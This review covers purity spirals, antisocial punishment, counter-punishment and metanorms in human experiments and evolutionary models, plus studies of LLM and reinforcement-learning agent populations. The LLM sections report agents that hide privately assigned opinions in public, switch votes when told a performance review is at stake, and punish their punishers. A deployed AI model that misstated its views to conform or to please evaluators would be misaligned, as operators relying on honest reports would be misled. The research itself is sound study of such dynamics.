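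The term "purity spiral" comes from journalism. Gavin Haynes used it as the title of a BBC radio documentary and explained it in an essay for UnHerd. Haynes (2020) describes a community that fixes on a single value with "no upper limit" and no agreed interpretation, so its members compete to be purer than one another. His examples include neo-Nazi groups and Mao's Red Guards, who split into factions that each claimed to represent true Maoism.

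Haynes's main case is a dispute about racism among knitters on Instagram. It began with a popular hashtag promoting diversity, but over several months the list of offences grew. One knitter had to apologise for comparing a planned trip to India to a flight to Mars. When another said she was taking a break because of online bullying, users denounced her too, so keeping quiet was no longer safe. Eventually they turned on the man who had started the hashtag. Kuran told Haynes that people trying to suppress dissent often punish even minor criticism, because tolerating small differences gives opponents something to organise around.

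Haynes's account is vivid but weak as evidence. He chose cases that fit the idea and sympathises openly with the accused, and none of the more than 20 activists he approached agreed to comment. A community may also raise its standards because its members have sincerely changed their minds. After the founder of the hashtag published his side, well over a thousand people sent him messages of support. This suggests some of them had been keeping quiet, but it doesn't show how many or why.

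A model can produce a spiral only if agents can vary how strict they are, rather than just comply or not, and gain by being stricter than the rest. Kuran's 1998 article *Ethnic Norms and Their Transformation through Reputational Cascades* comes close to such a model. It analyses how ethnic norms become more demanding when people protect their reputations by displaying more ethnic behaviour, which pressures others to do the same.

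Some simple algebra shows when such a process would stop. Let *m* be the group's average strictness in the last round. Each agent wants to be stricter than that by a margin *d*, but also finds strictness a burden, with weight *k*. If it chooses the level *x* that minimises

(*x* − *m* − *d*)² + *kx*²,

it will pick

*x* = (*m* + *d*)/(1 + *k*).

If strictness is no burden (*k* = 0), the average rises by *d* every round without end. Otherwise it levels off at *d*/*k*. With a margin of 1, it stops at 20 if *k* is 0.05 and at 100 if *k* is 0.01. In Kamei and colleagues' model of observers, the margin is negative, so the average falls. A spiral is therefore most likely where strictness is only a small burden on its advocates, for example when they mostly make demands of other people.

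Departures can raise the standard further. If ten members have strictness levels from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the three mildest leave or the others expel them, the average rises to 7 although nobody has changed their mind. Haynes reports that the atheist movement of the 2000s ended in this way, with infighting, ever more elaborate rules about who could speak, and the loss of half its audience.

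### Conformity among language-model agents

Language-model agents can settle on a shared rule without punishing one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. Whole groups still converged on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

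The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. After the reverse history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have missed this bias.

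Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how many agents that always played the other letter were needed to overturn an established convention. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%. Small committed minorities can thus succeed by imitation as well as by sanction. But none of these agents disliked either letter, and they lost points for a mismatch under the rules of the game, not because another agent chose to punish them.

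Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and known its expected outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they asked took the game to have a single opponent, and that a memorised outcome could not explain why a minority could reverse a settled convention. This is a good defence when the conventions are arbitrary letters, but it would be weaker for a rerun of the emperor's story, which is certainly in the models' training data.

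More recent work gives agents a private opinion to suppress. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents into group discussions of rules such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 agents that they privately opposed the rule and four that they supported it. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of the opponents did not oppose the rule in public. These figures probably overstate active support, because a neutral statement counted as conforming. The prompts also told opponents that others seemed to approve of the rule and that they should try to fit in. With both lines removed, conformity was still between 52% and 92%.

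When an added message voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, most groups changed little. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26% with any other model. When the message instead reported an anonymous poll showing 80% opposition, GPT-4o groups shifted in only 25% of scenarios, and groups running Kimi-K2.7 never shifted. This suggests that misjudging one another was not the only reason the agents kept quiet, although they may not have believed the poll or may have been continuing the tone of the conversation. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tests a related failure, in which agents that decide correctly alone make mistakes after reading ambiguous comments as signs of a private group norm that doesn't exist.

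*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates imitation from social pressure more directly. Each of six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, after hearing that the other members preferred the fruit it did not. Four models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but switched far more often when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six also switched more often when the others had seen the room and so had better information, which is a reason to imitate them. Inside one Llama model, the two kinds of influence changed the early layers' activity in different directions. An operator who wants honest votes from such agents could start with a secret ballot.

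None of these three conformity experiments let agents punish a dissenter, so they can't show false enforcement. A version of the wine experiment could show it by comparing the grades that conforming agents give a dissenter in public and in secret. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, 2026) hints at what to look for. When a persistently biased minority joined a group of neutral agents, the group's rhetoric sometimes converged strongly while its stated opinions moved only moderately.

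There is less sign of escalation. In people, discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for this effect among language-model agents and found practically no average shift (−0.09 scale points across 24 configurations). More discussion did not produce the predicted polarization. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tried two conditions meant to drive agents apart, and neither polarized any of the models tested. When agents started with firmly assigned positions, discussion made those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 converge. A fifth of the Claude agents switched sides, while none did without discussion. Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash largely held their positions.

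*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites other work, from 2025, in which agents interacting over networks formed echo chambers and polarized in human-like ways. Discussion alone is still a weak test for a purity spiral, because agents gain nothing by sounding stricter than the rest. An operator who ranked agents by how many violations they reported would give them a reason to sound stricter.

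## Retaliation and the punishment of cooperators

If every agent can punish, violators can fine the agents that fined them, or agents whose cooperation makes them look bad. Punishing agents for cooperating or for punishing a violator is called antisocial punishment. It complicates any metanorm, because enforcing a metanorm and taking revenge both involve punishing agents for how they punished.

### Fining the people who contribute

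In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the four-player game described earlier, including its three-for-one punishment, with students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. A punishment counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

In some cities, players punished low contributors almost exclusively, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. Average contributions ranged from 18.0 of 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90), and in some places it cancelled the usual benefit of punishment. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of offences such as tax evasion.

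*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that antisocial punishment may cause the low cooperation it is correlated with, rather than result from it. In the study's own experiment, which varied how many people cooperated in a two-player game, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

The damage also depends on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment harmed cooperation in the ordinary public goods game. But when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and players used it less.

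Even groups that cooperate well contain some antisocial punishers. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) used data from earlier experiments to measure how much punishment was aimed at a group's highest contributor. The share, by value, was 18% in two American experiments and 32% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. In the American data, each unit taken from a top contributor lowered that person's next contribution by about half a unit, roughly as much as the same punishment raised a bottom contributor's.

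Revenge was a much more common motive for punishing high contributors than contempt for their "goody goody" behaviour, which one subject gave as his reason. In the American experiments, at least 70% of the punishment aimed at top contributors, by value, came from people who had been punished in the previous round. They could not know who had punished them, so they punished the people they thought most likely to have done it.

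### Hitting back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) describes an experiment in which players contributed to a public good, punished one another, and then learned who had punished them. In a third stage, players could punish only those who had punished them. Nikiforakis reports that players answered about a quarter of all punishments this way, that cooperation broke down, and that groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

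The working-paper version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports average contributions, out of 20, for groups that stayed together for ten rounds.

| Stages available | All rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punishment only (three groups) | 14.8 | 12.5 |

Counter-punishment therefore removed more than half of the gain from punishment, and by the last round about four fifths of it. When Nikiforakis reshuffled the groups every round, the three sessions averaged about 5.0 with both stages and 3.6 with neither. (The working paper prints an overall average of 3.77 for the first figure, which does not match its own session results.)

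Even infrequent retaliation had this effect. Cooperators punished less than Fehr and Gächter's subjects had, despite having more free riders to punish. Only about 30% of the people they punished then contributed more, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. In one group, three members contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions instead.

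The risk of retaliation makes the second-order free-rider problem worse, because only the punisher bears it. Nikiforakis noted that his design did not let participants punish cooperators who had failed to punish free riders, and that allowing this might help.

### What the second stage reveals

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, let players respond to punishment with further punishment. They put 120 students at the University of Rennes into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with six groups in each version of the game. Each punishment point cut the target's income from the round by a tenth. Everyone always saw what the others had contributed. Three versions had a second punishment stage after the first, and differed only in what players knew about who had punished whom. Players' labels changed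 every round, so nobody could act on a grudge against a particular person in a later round.

| Version | What a player knew before punishing again | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No Revenge | Who punished the others, but not who punished the player | 16.2 |
| Baseline | No second stage | 15.5 |
| Full Information | Who punished whom | 10.6 |
| Six-stage | Who punished whom, over five punishment stages | 9.9 |
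| Revenge Only | Only who punished the player | 7.2 |

In all these versions, players could punish anyone in the second stage, but they could aim revenge accurately only if they knew who had punished them. Knowing this lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players could not see how others had been treated (Baseline compared with Revenge Only) and by 5.6 tokens when they could (No Revenge compared with Full Information). Both differences were statistically significant.

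The information needed to enforce a metanorm had a weaker effect. In No Revenge and Full Information, players punished those who had punished less than average, who then punished more in the next round. But contributions were only 0.7 tokens higher in No Revenge than in Baseline and 3.4 tokens higher in Full Information than in Revenge Only, and neither difference was significant. With six groups per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. There was also little room to improve on the Baseline, since five of the six No Revenge groups contributed more than 85% of their tokens.

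Hiding the punisher's identity did not completely stop revenge. In No Revenge, players who had received more punishment punished others more, apparently assuming that anyone who was harsh to other people had been harsh to them too.

Outcomes were worse with more stages. In one round of the six-stage game, a player who had contributed 12 tokens gave five punishment points to one who had contributed nothing. The free rider gave one back, the contributor gave three, the free rider two, and the contributor two more. Players in this version gave an average of 4.1 points each per round, nearly three times as many as in any other version. Average earnings stayed below 20 tokens throughout, less than players would have earned by all keeping their tokens in a game without punishment. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also report that punishment jumped at the final stage, when nobody could retaliate.

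### Showing the kind of punishment instead of the target

The Brown University experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues involved 128 students in groups of four, who played 18 rounds and received 10 experimental dollars in each. After every third round, the screen listed how much each person had spent on punishing below-average, average and above-average contributors, but not which individuals they had punished. Players could then pay 25 cents to take a dollar from anyone on the list. Half of the sessions listed only the player's own group, and the other half listed all 16 people in the room.

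This design helped players discipline those who punished high contributors. In the own-group version, each dollar of punishment aimed at high contributors drew about 86 cents of punishment in return, compared with 29 cents for each dollar aimed at low contributors. By the last round, nobody in either version punished a top contributor.

Players also punished the good punishers, though less severely. The players who did this were often free riders who had been fined themselves. Both kinds of punisher then became more cautious. Players who had punished nobody received the least punishment, the opposite of what a metanorm requires.

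*Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) describes the gains in contributions and efficiency from second-order punishment as slight and not significant. An earlier version from 2004 compared earnings with those in two similar experiments that lacked the second-order stage. In one-tailed tests, earnings were significantly higher than in the ten-round experiment and in the two experiments combined, but not significantly higher than in the 20-round experiment alone. Fu, Ji and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, which compares games with no punishment, with one order of punishment, and with punishment that could itself be punished.

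A group can also restrict who may be punished. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe another experiment in which groups voted on whether to allow members to punish low, average or high contributors. In 160 votes, no group had a majority for allowing the punishment of high contributors. Groups that allowed only the punishment of low contributors tended to contribute and earn more. Antisocial punishers seem to be a minority in such groups, but they can do a lot of damage when each member decides alone whom to punish.

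### When every kind of punishment is available

Most early models of punishment excluded antisocial punishers. David Rand and Martin Nowak (2011) included them in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*. In an optional game, players can contribute, free-ride or stay out. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains that those who stay out receive a fixed payoff, which is higher than they would get in a group where nobody contributes but lower than in one where everybody does. Earlier models had used the option to stay out to explain how the punishment of free riders could get started.

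Rand and Nowak modelled contributors, free riders and abstainers, and let each type punish any combination of the three. This gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, where earlier models allowed only a few. With the full set available, punishment no longer increased cooperation. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that selection also favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

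Suppose groups have five members, each contributor puts in 1, the game triples the pool and shares it equally among participants, and an abstainer receives 1. If everybody contributes, each earns 2. A free rider among four contributors earns 2.4, so free riders spread. Once nobody contributes, participants earn 0, so abstainers spread. Among abstainers, two contributors who land in the same group earn 2 each, so contributors spread again.

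| Most of the population | Newcomers that can spread | Their advantage | Punishment that stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Free riders | 0.4 | Fining free riders |
| Free riders | Abstainers | 1 | Fining abstainers |
| Abstainers | Contributors, two to a group | 1 | Fining contributors |

In every row, it is enough for each established member of the group to fine each newcomer 0.5. A lone free rider or lone abstainer then loses 2, and two contributors facing three abstainers lose 1.5 each. Punishers lose very little while newcomers are rare.

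If a model allows only the punishment in the first row, only contributors can defend their position, so they come to dominate. If it allows all three kinds, every type can defend itself and contributors lose that advantage. The abstainers in the last row gain by punishing contributors, whose cooperation would make the group richer. Szolnoki and Perc (2017) summarise the result in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, writing that punishment becomes a way for players to protect themselves against competitors.

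Antisocial punishers can organise too, so organising the punishers does not remove the problem. García and Traulsen (2019) also allowed every possible strategy in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. Coordinated punishment of free riders could emerge from individual interactions in their model, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited how long it lasted.

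### How free riders can shield cooperators

Szolnoki and Perc found an exception that depends on agents' locations. Their players occupy a square grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups, each made up of a player and its four nearest neighbours. Players cannot opt out of the game. The payoffs from one group for the four strategies are as follows, where *s* is the player's share of the pool.

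| Strategy | Payoff from one group |
|---|---|
| Plain contributor | *s* − 1 − *β* × (share of punishing free riders) |
| Plain free rider | *s* − *β* × (share of punishing contributors) |
| Punishing contributor | *s* − 1 − *β* × (share of punishing free riders) − *γ* × (share of all free riders) |
| Punishing free rider | *s* − *β* × (share of punishing contributors) − *γ* × (share of all contributors) |

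The shares are proportions of the four other members. A player loses *β* if all four punish it and *γ* if it punishes all four. Both amounts are the same for contributors and free riders, so neither type of player is better equipped to punish. The game multiplies each contribution of 1 by *r* and divides the result among the five members. Players tend to copy neighbours that earn more.

If players met at random, punishment would make no difference to the outcome. Contributors would win if *r* were above the group size of five and lose if it were below. On the grid, contributors can survive at lower values because they cluster and benefit from one another's contributions. At *r* = 3.8, they survive without any punishment, and free riders who punish survive only within a tiny range of fines and costs.

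At *r* = 3, clustering is no longer enough for contributors to survive. In a population of only punishing contributors and punishing free riders, the contributors die out whatever the values of *β* and *γ*. But when plain free riders are also present, punishing contributors can take over the whole grid.

The payoffs explain this reversal. A punishing free rider earns less than a plain one by *γ* times the share of contributors around it. If *γ* is 0.36 and two of the other four group members contribute, the difference is 0.18 per group. With no contributors nearby, the two earn the same. Plain free riders therefore displace punishing ones only near contributors. They form a thin layer around a cluster of punishing contributors and spread outward, while the contributors, who can beat plain free riders, spread into the layer from behind. Szolnoki and Perc showed that a large cluster without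 this layer shrank, while a small one with it grew until it filled the grid.

The plain free riders are second-order free riders on antisocial punishment, because they benefit from low standards but leave others to punish those who would raise them. Making punishers give up more of their own payoff can therefore help the contributors, up to a point, by weakening the punishing free riders, their most dangerous opponents. If punishers give up too little, the three types replace one another in a cycle or the punishing free riders win. If they give up too much for the fine they impose, free riders win and contributors die out.

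The shield needs lasting local ties and plenty of space. Even on a grid of 640,000 players, contributors who punish nearly died out before one cluster began to grow. An operator that matches agents at random would not get this protection. The shield also exists only because nobody punishes plain free riders for leaving contributors alone. If the free riders who punish adopted a metanorm of fining them for it, plain free riders could lose their advantage and the shield might never form, which would do more harm in this setting than an occasional act of revenge.

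### A defects, B punishes A, C punishes B

Agents in these models always know who contributed, but in practice an agent may see a punishment without knowing what led to it. Suppose A contributes nothing, B fines A, and C then fines B. Another agent that sees only the two fines cannot tell whether C is enforcing a norm or helping a violator.

| Possible background | What C is doing | Information that would help settle it |
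|---|---|---|
| C free-rides too and wants B to stop | Protecting violators | C's contributions, and earlier fines from B |
| C did not see A's violation | Defending a supposed cooperator | What C was able to observe |
| B's fine was far above the agreed penalty | Enforcing a limit on punishment | The agreed penalty and the size of the fine |
| B also contributed nothing | Punishing an ordinary violation | B's contribution |

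An observer first needs to know what A contributed, because B's fine could itself be antisocial. Even a complete record of the episode may not show C's purpose, since C might be a reliable contributor who is also A's ally. To detect such an alliance, an observer would have to check how C treated punishers in cases that did not involve A. People tend to guess at motives when they lack this information, and *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment* links retaliation to the bad motives people attribute to a punisher. Groups of language-model agents have also punished their punishers.

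When agents mistake a violator for a cooperator, a metanorm can lead them to punish whoever enforced the norm. Suppose agents must fine anyone who ignores a violation and anyone who fines a cooperator. Everyone sees every fine, but each bystander sees A's violation only with probability *q*. B sees the violation, and the bystanders who also see it know that B did. If B does nothing, these bystanders fine B for ignoring the violation. If B fines A, the bystanders who missed the violation assume A cooperated and fine B for punishing a cooperator.

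Let a fine take *ρ* from its target and *φ* from the punisher, in a group of *N*. B can then expect to lose *φ* + (1 − *q*)(*N* − 2)*ρ* by punishing A and *q*(*N* − 2)*ρ* by doing nothing. Punishing is the better choice only if

*q* > ½ + *φ*/[2(*N* − 2)*ρ*].

With four players and fines that take 6 tokens from the target and 2 from the punisher, agents under the metanorm learn to ignore violations unless each bystander has at least a 58% chance of seeing one. In a group of 20, the threshold is slightly more than 50%.

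Even when visibility is good, some bystanders may miss A's violation and wrongly fine B for punishing A. In a group of 20, if each of the 18 bystanders has a 90% chance of seeing what A did, B receives an average of 1.8 undeserved fines. Bystanders who saw the violation may then fine those who fined B, mistaking them for A's allies. A's real allies can fine B too and claim that they did not see the violation.

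Telling agents to do nothing unless they saw the original act would protect B, but would also protect anyone who attacked a cooperator unobserved. It might be better to require each fine to refer to a record of the violation it answers, so that C could check A's contribution before judging B. This works only if the records are reliable, because an agent could file a false report against an agent that had complied. The operator could show B's identity to everyone except A, as in the No Revenge experiment, but software agents that can message one another might pass the name on.

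## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to sanction

In the models described so far, an agent that decides to punish simply does so. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with random actions and has to discover that one of them hurts other agents, learn to aim it, and find out whether it is worth using. Researchers usually study this in simple video-game worlds, where agents gather food and can fire a short-range beam at one another. A hit takes points from the target or freezes it for a while. Firing may also take points from the shooter, and it always uses time the shooter could have spent gathering food.

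### The gradient against punishing

These agents learn to maximise total reward, but they give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. Discounting weakens the incentive to punish, because the shared benefit of punishment comes only after the target has learned to behave better, which may take many games.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, express the second-order problem as a gradient, the direction in which training pushes an agent's behaviour. In their one-round public goods game, each of ten agents can contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and also punish defectors. A punisher pays *k* for each defector. If an agent shifts some probability from merely contributing to contributing and punishing, its expected payoff changes at a rate of

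−*k* × (expected number of defectors among the others).

In their example *k* is 0.35, so with three expected defectors the rate is −1.05. Training therefore moves the agent away from punishing whenever it expects anyone to defect. If it expects no defectors, the rate is zero and its payoffs do nothing to keep it punishing, as in Axelrod's program when nobody broke the norm.

The formula leaves out deterrence because the game lasts only one round. In longer games, though, Dong and colleagues saw cooperation rise as some agents learned to reward or punish others, then fall as the rest left the sanctioning to them.

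They also tried a metanorm in the one-round game, with punishers fining contributors who did not punish. Universal punishment then became stable, but only populations that started close enough to it reached it. Of the three runs they illustrate, one reached universal punishment and two ended in the familiar cycle of contributors, defectors and agents that stay out.

### Poisonous berries

The best-known study of learned enforcement avoids this gradient by rewarding agents for punishing. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents moved around a small world with berries in 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous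 berry, each berry it ate earned only 1 point.

The researchers compared three versions of the game: one with no taboos, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with a second taboo on a harmless berry as well. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour in the other agents' view but could not see its own mark. Firing the beam at another agent had the following effects.

| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Group total |
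|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | 35 | −55 |

A hit also removed the mark. Since a taboo berry gave at most 4 points, eating one was worthwhile only if the chance of punishment was below about 11%.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. By the time the poison took effect, they had eaten many other berries and could not easily tell which one was poisonous. Training also processed their experience in segments of 100 steps, and a poisonous berry and its effect never fell in the same segment, which probably made the connection harder to learn. A taboo solved this problem because agents received a large penalty soon after eating the berry.

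The agents learned to enforce the taboo before they learned to obey it. They first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to eat fewer taboo berries. Groups with the taboo eventually earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. At 20 points for each correct punishment and 3 points lost on each berry eaten while poisoned, a punishment had to prevent the poisoning losses on about seven berries to be worthwhile for the group.

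### Practice on a pointless rule

Groups with both taboos temporarily earned more in the middle of training than groups with only the useful taboo, even though the second taboo led agents to punish one another over a harmless berry. At first, agents with both taboos ate more taboo berries and punished more often. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total and spent less time poisoned. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, the difference in earnings was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but the sixth result was no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

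Köster and colleagues explain this result by the extra practice at punishing that a second taboo gives agents. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. To avoid a taboo berry, agents must learn its particular colour, which is easier when others punish violations quickly and reliably. In support of this, among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not significant.

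The researchers also switched off learning and placed single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to shoot a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. They had evidently learned these responses themselves and were not just reacting to a more orderly group.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), tested other settings. The benefit of the pointless taboo tended to grow with the number of agents, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect, but not steadily. It was largest with eight agents, the number in the main experiment, so the gain may differ in size in other environments. Some populations with only the useful taboo also went back to shooting unmarked agents, while those with both taboos did not.

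According to DeepMind's summary of the study, the result depends on agents having to learn enforcement. In Axelrod's game, an agent that is willing to punish does so without effort or error, so extra practice would be useless. Even if agents do need practice, a designer could probably train them on the pointless taboo and drop it before deploying them.

### What the bounty leaves out

Punishing a marked agent earned 15 points, nearly as much as four berries. Because the first hit removed the mark, an agent that left the punishing to another agent missed the reward. A second-order free rider therefore did worse than an enforcer, whereas free riders usually do better. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and that their experiment does not explain where such a reward would come from.

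Their agents also did not punish bystanders, meaning agents that ignored a violation. The researchers conjecture that agents would learn to do so if the game marked bystanders as well as violators. That seems likely if punishing a bystander earned the same reward as punishing a violator, but then the designer would be supplying the incentive for the metanorm too.

The game also lacks an ordinary free-rider problem. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that the berries were abundant, so the agents faced no conflict between their own interests and the group's. Each agent benefited from avoiding poison. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule once they gain from enforcing it, and that they learn faster with more practice, but it cannot show that they would enforce a rule if doing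 so left them worse off.

A bounty has another drawback that doesn't show up in the berry world. Enforcers earn more when others break the rules, and they earn as much from enforcing a pointless rule as a useful one. Agents that could propose rules or tempt others to break them would therefore have a reason to do so.

### Silly rules as evidence of enforcement

Köster and colleagues took the term "silly rule" from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), where it means a rule that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. The people who follow such rules may care about them deeply. One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who make far more arrows than they need. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine trips, and the hunters used only nine of them. The one man who made overlong arrows with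 brightly coloured feathers was an outsider, and the others mocked him.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules let people see, at little risk, whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who obeys a rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave the group at any time, and staying is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers, leaving aside what punishers spend.

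The value of the extra observations depends on how uncertain the members are. In the simulations, 60% of members were punishers. When members started with the equivalent of 50 past observations, one encounter with a non-punisher lowered their estimate of this share from 60% to 59%. When they started with the equivalent of two, one encounter lowered it to 40%, and some members left a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules let them correct such mistakes without losing points to violations of important rules. When 90% of interactions concerned silly rules, about three quarters of groups hit by a shock of this kind still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.

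If the share of punishers really had fallen to 40%, silly rules also helped members leave sooner. Groups with many silly rules collapsed earlier, which saved their members from further losses.

These benefits disappear if punishers lose too many points enforcing rules. Punishers in the model give up points to signal that they are willing to punish, even when the rule is silly. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, only one in 20 concerns an important rule. At 0.02 points per signal, a punisher loses 0.4 points on signals for each important interaction but gains only 0.1 points from it on average. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed quickly at this rate, while groups with few kept their members.

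The argument also assumes that the same members enforce both kinds of rule. Each member of the simulated groups punishes either every violation or none, so a bystander's reaction to a silly violation perfectly predicts its reaction to a serious one. But people who enforce a dress code to look loyal may ignore a theft, and a neural network may learn the two responses separately. Before using a harmless rule to check that agents still enforce an important one, an operator would have to test whether agents that enforce the first also enforce the second.

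Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that if many self-driving cars ignored the silly rules of the road, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether other people still enforce the important ones.

### A loss of three and a gain of two

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether agents would learn to punish at a loss. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another game (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the version.

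Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. Punishers of defectors then received a reward of 7 points in one scheme and 12 in the other, for a net loss of 3 points in the first and a net gain of 2 in the second.

Every agent also had a public reputation. It rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In half the versions, agents could use these scores to choose their partners. An agent that others chose played more games, so a good reputation might have made up for the 3-point loss.

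In the first scheme, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, with or without partner selection. In the second, every version ended with high cooperation. Partner selection may have failed to help because agents could earn a good reputation just by cooperating. In the second scheme, agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time but did not generally prefer punishers. Reputation might still be enough in a game where being chosen was worth more.

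All the remaining results come from the second scheme, in which punishing defectors is profitable.

| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Highest | Almost disappeared |
| Outsiders | Higher | In between | Continued |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued |

More cooperation did not bring more reward, because agents kept punishing cooperators. Each such mistake took 13 points from the group, while punishing a defector took only 1 once the reward is included. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that populations with third-party punishment began cooperating so early that agents had too few defectors to learn from. With direct punishment alone, the population first had a long period of defection and indiscriminate punishment, and its agents learned to tell defectors from cooperators. The silly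 rule seems to have helped Köster's agents in the same way, by giving them more violators to practise on.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) proposes a learning method that matches punishment to the severity of the defection, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' agents adjusted penalties to an offender's record. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares two ways of writing rules for groups of language-model agents. An evolutionary search produced rules that told agents to give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When the agents wrote the rules by deliberating, they never proposed this in 30 runs. They preferred penalties that an overseer or the simulation would administer, so that no agent would have to give up payoff to punish another.

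### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry world and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designers decided what counted as a violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents worked this out from one another's behaviour. Every agent could see each time one agent had the chance to shoot another, and whether it did. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish a given agent.

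The designers then gave each agent a bonus for shooting when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for shooting when it did not. An agent that did not shoot received neither. This reward scheme resembles the tendency to copy the majority in Henrich and Boyd's model, but here the designers built the tendency into the reward. It is not a metanorm, because nobody penalises an agent for failing to punish.

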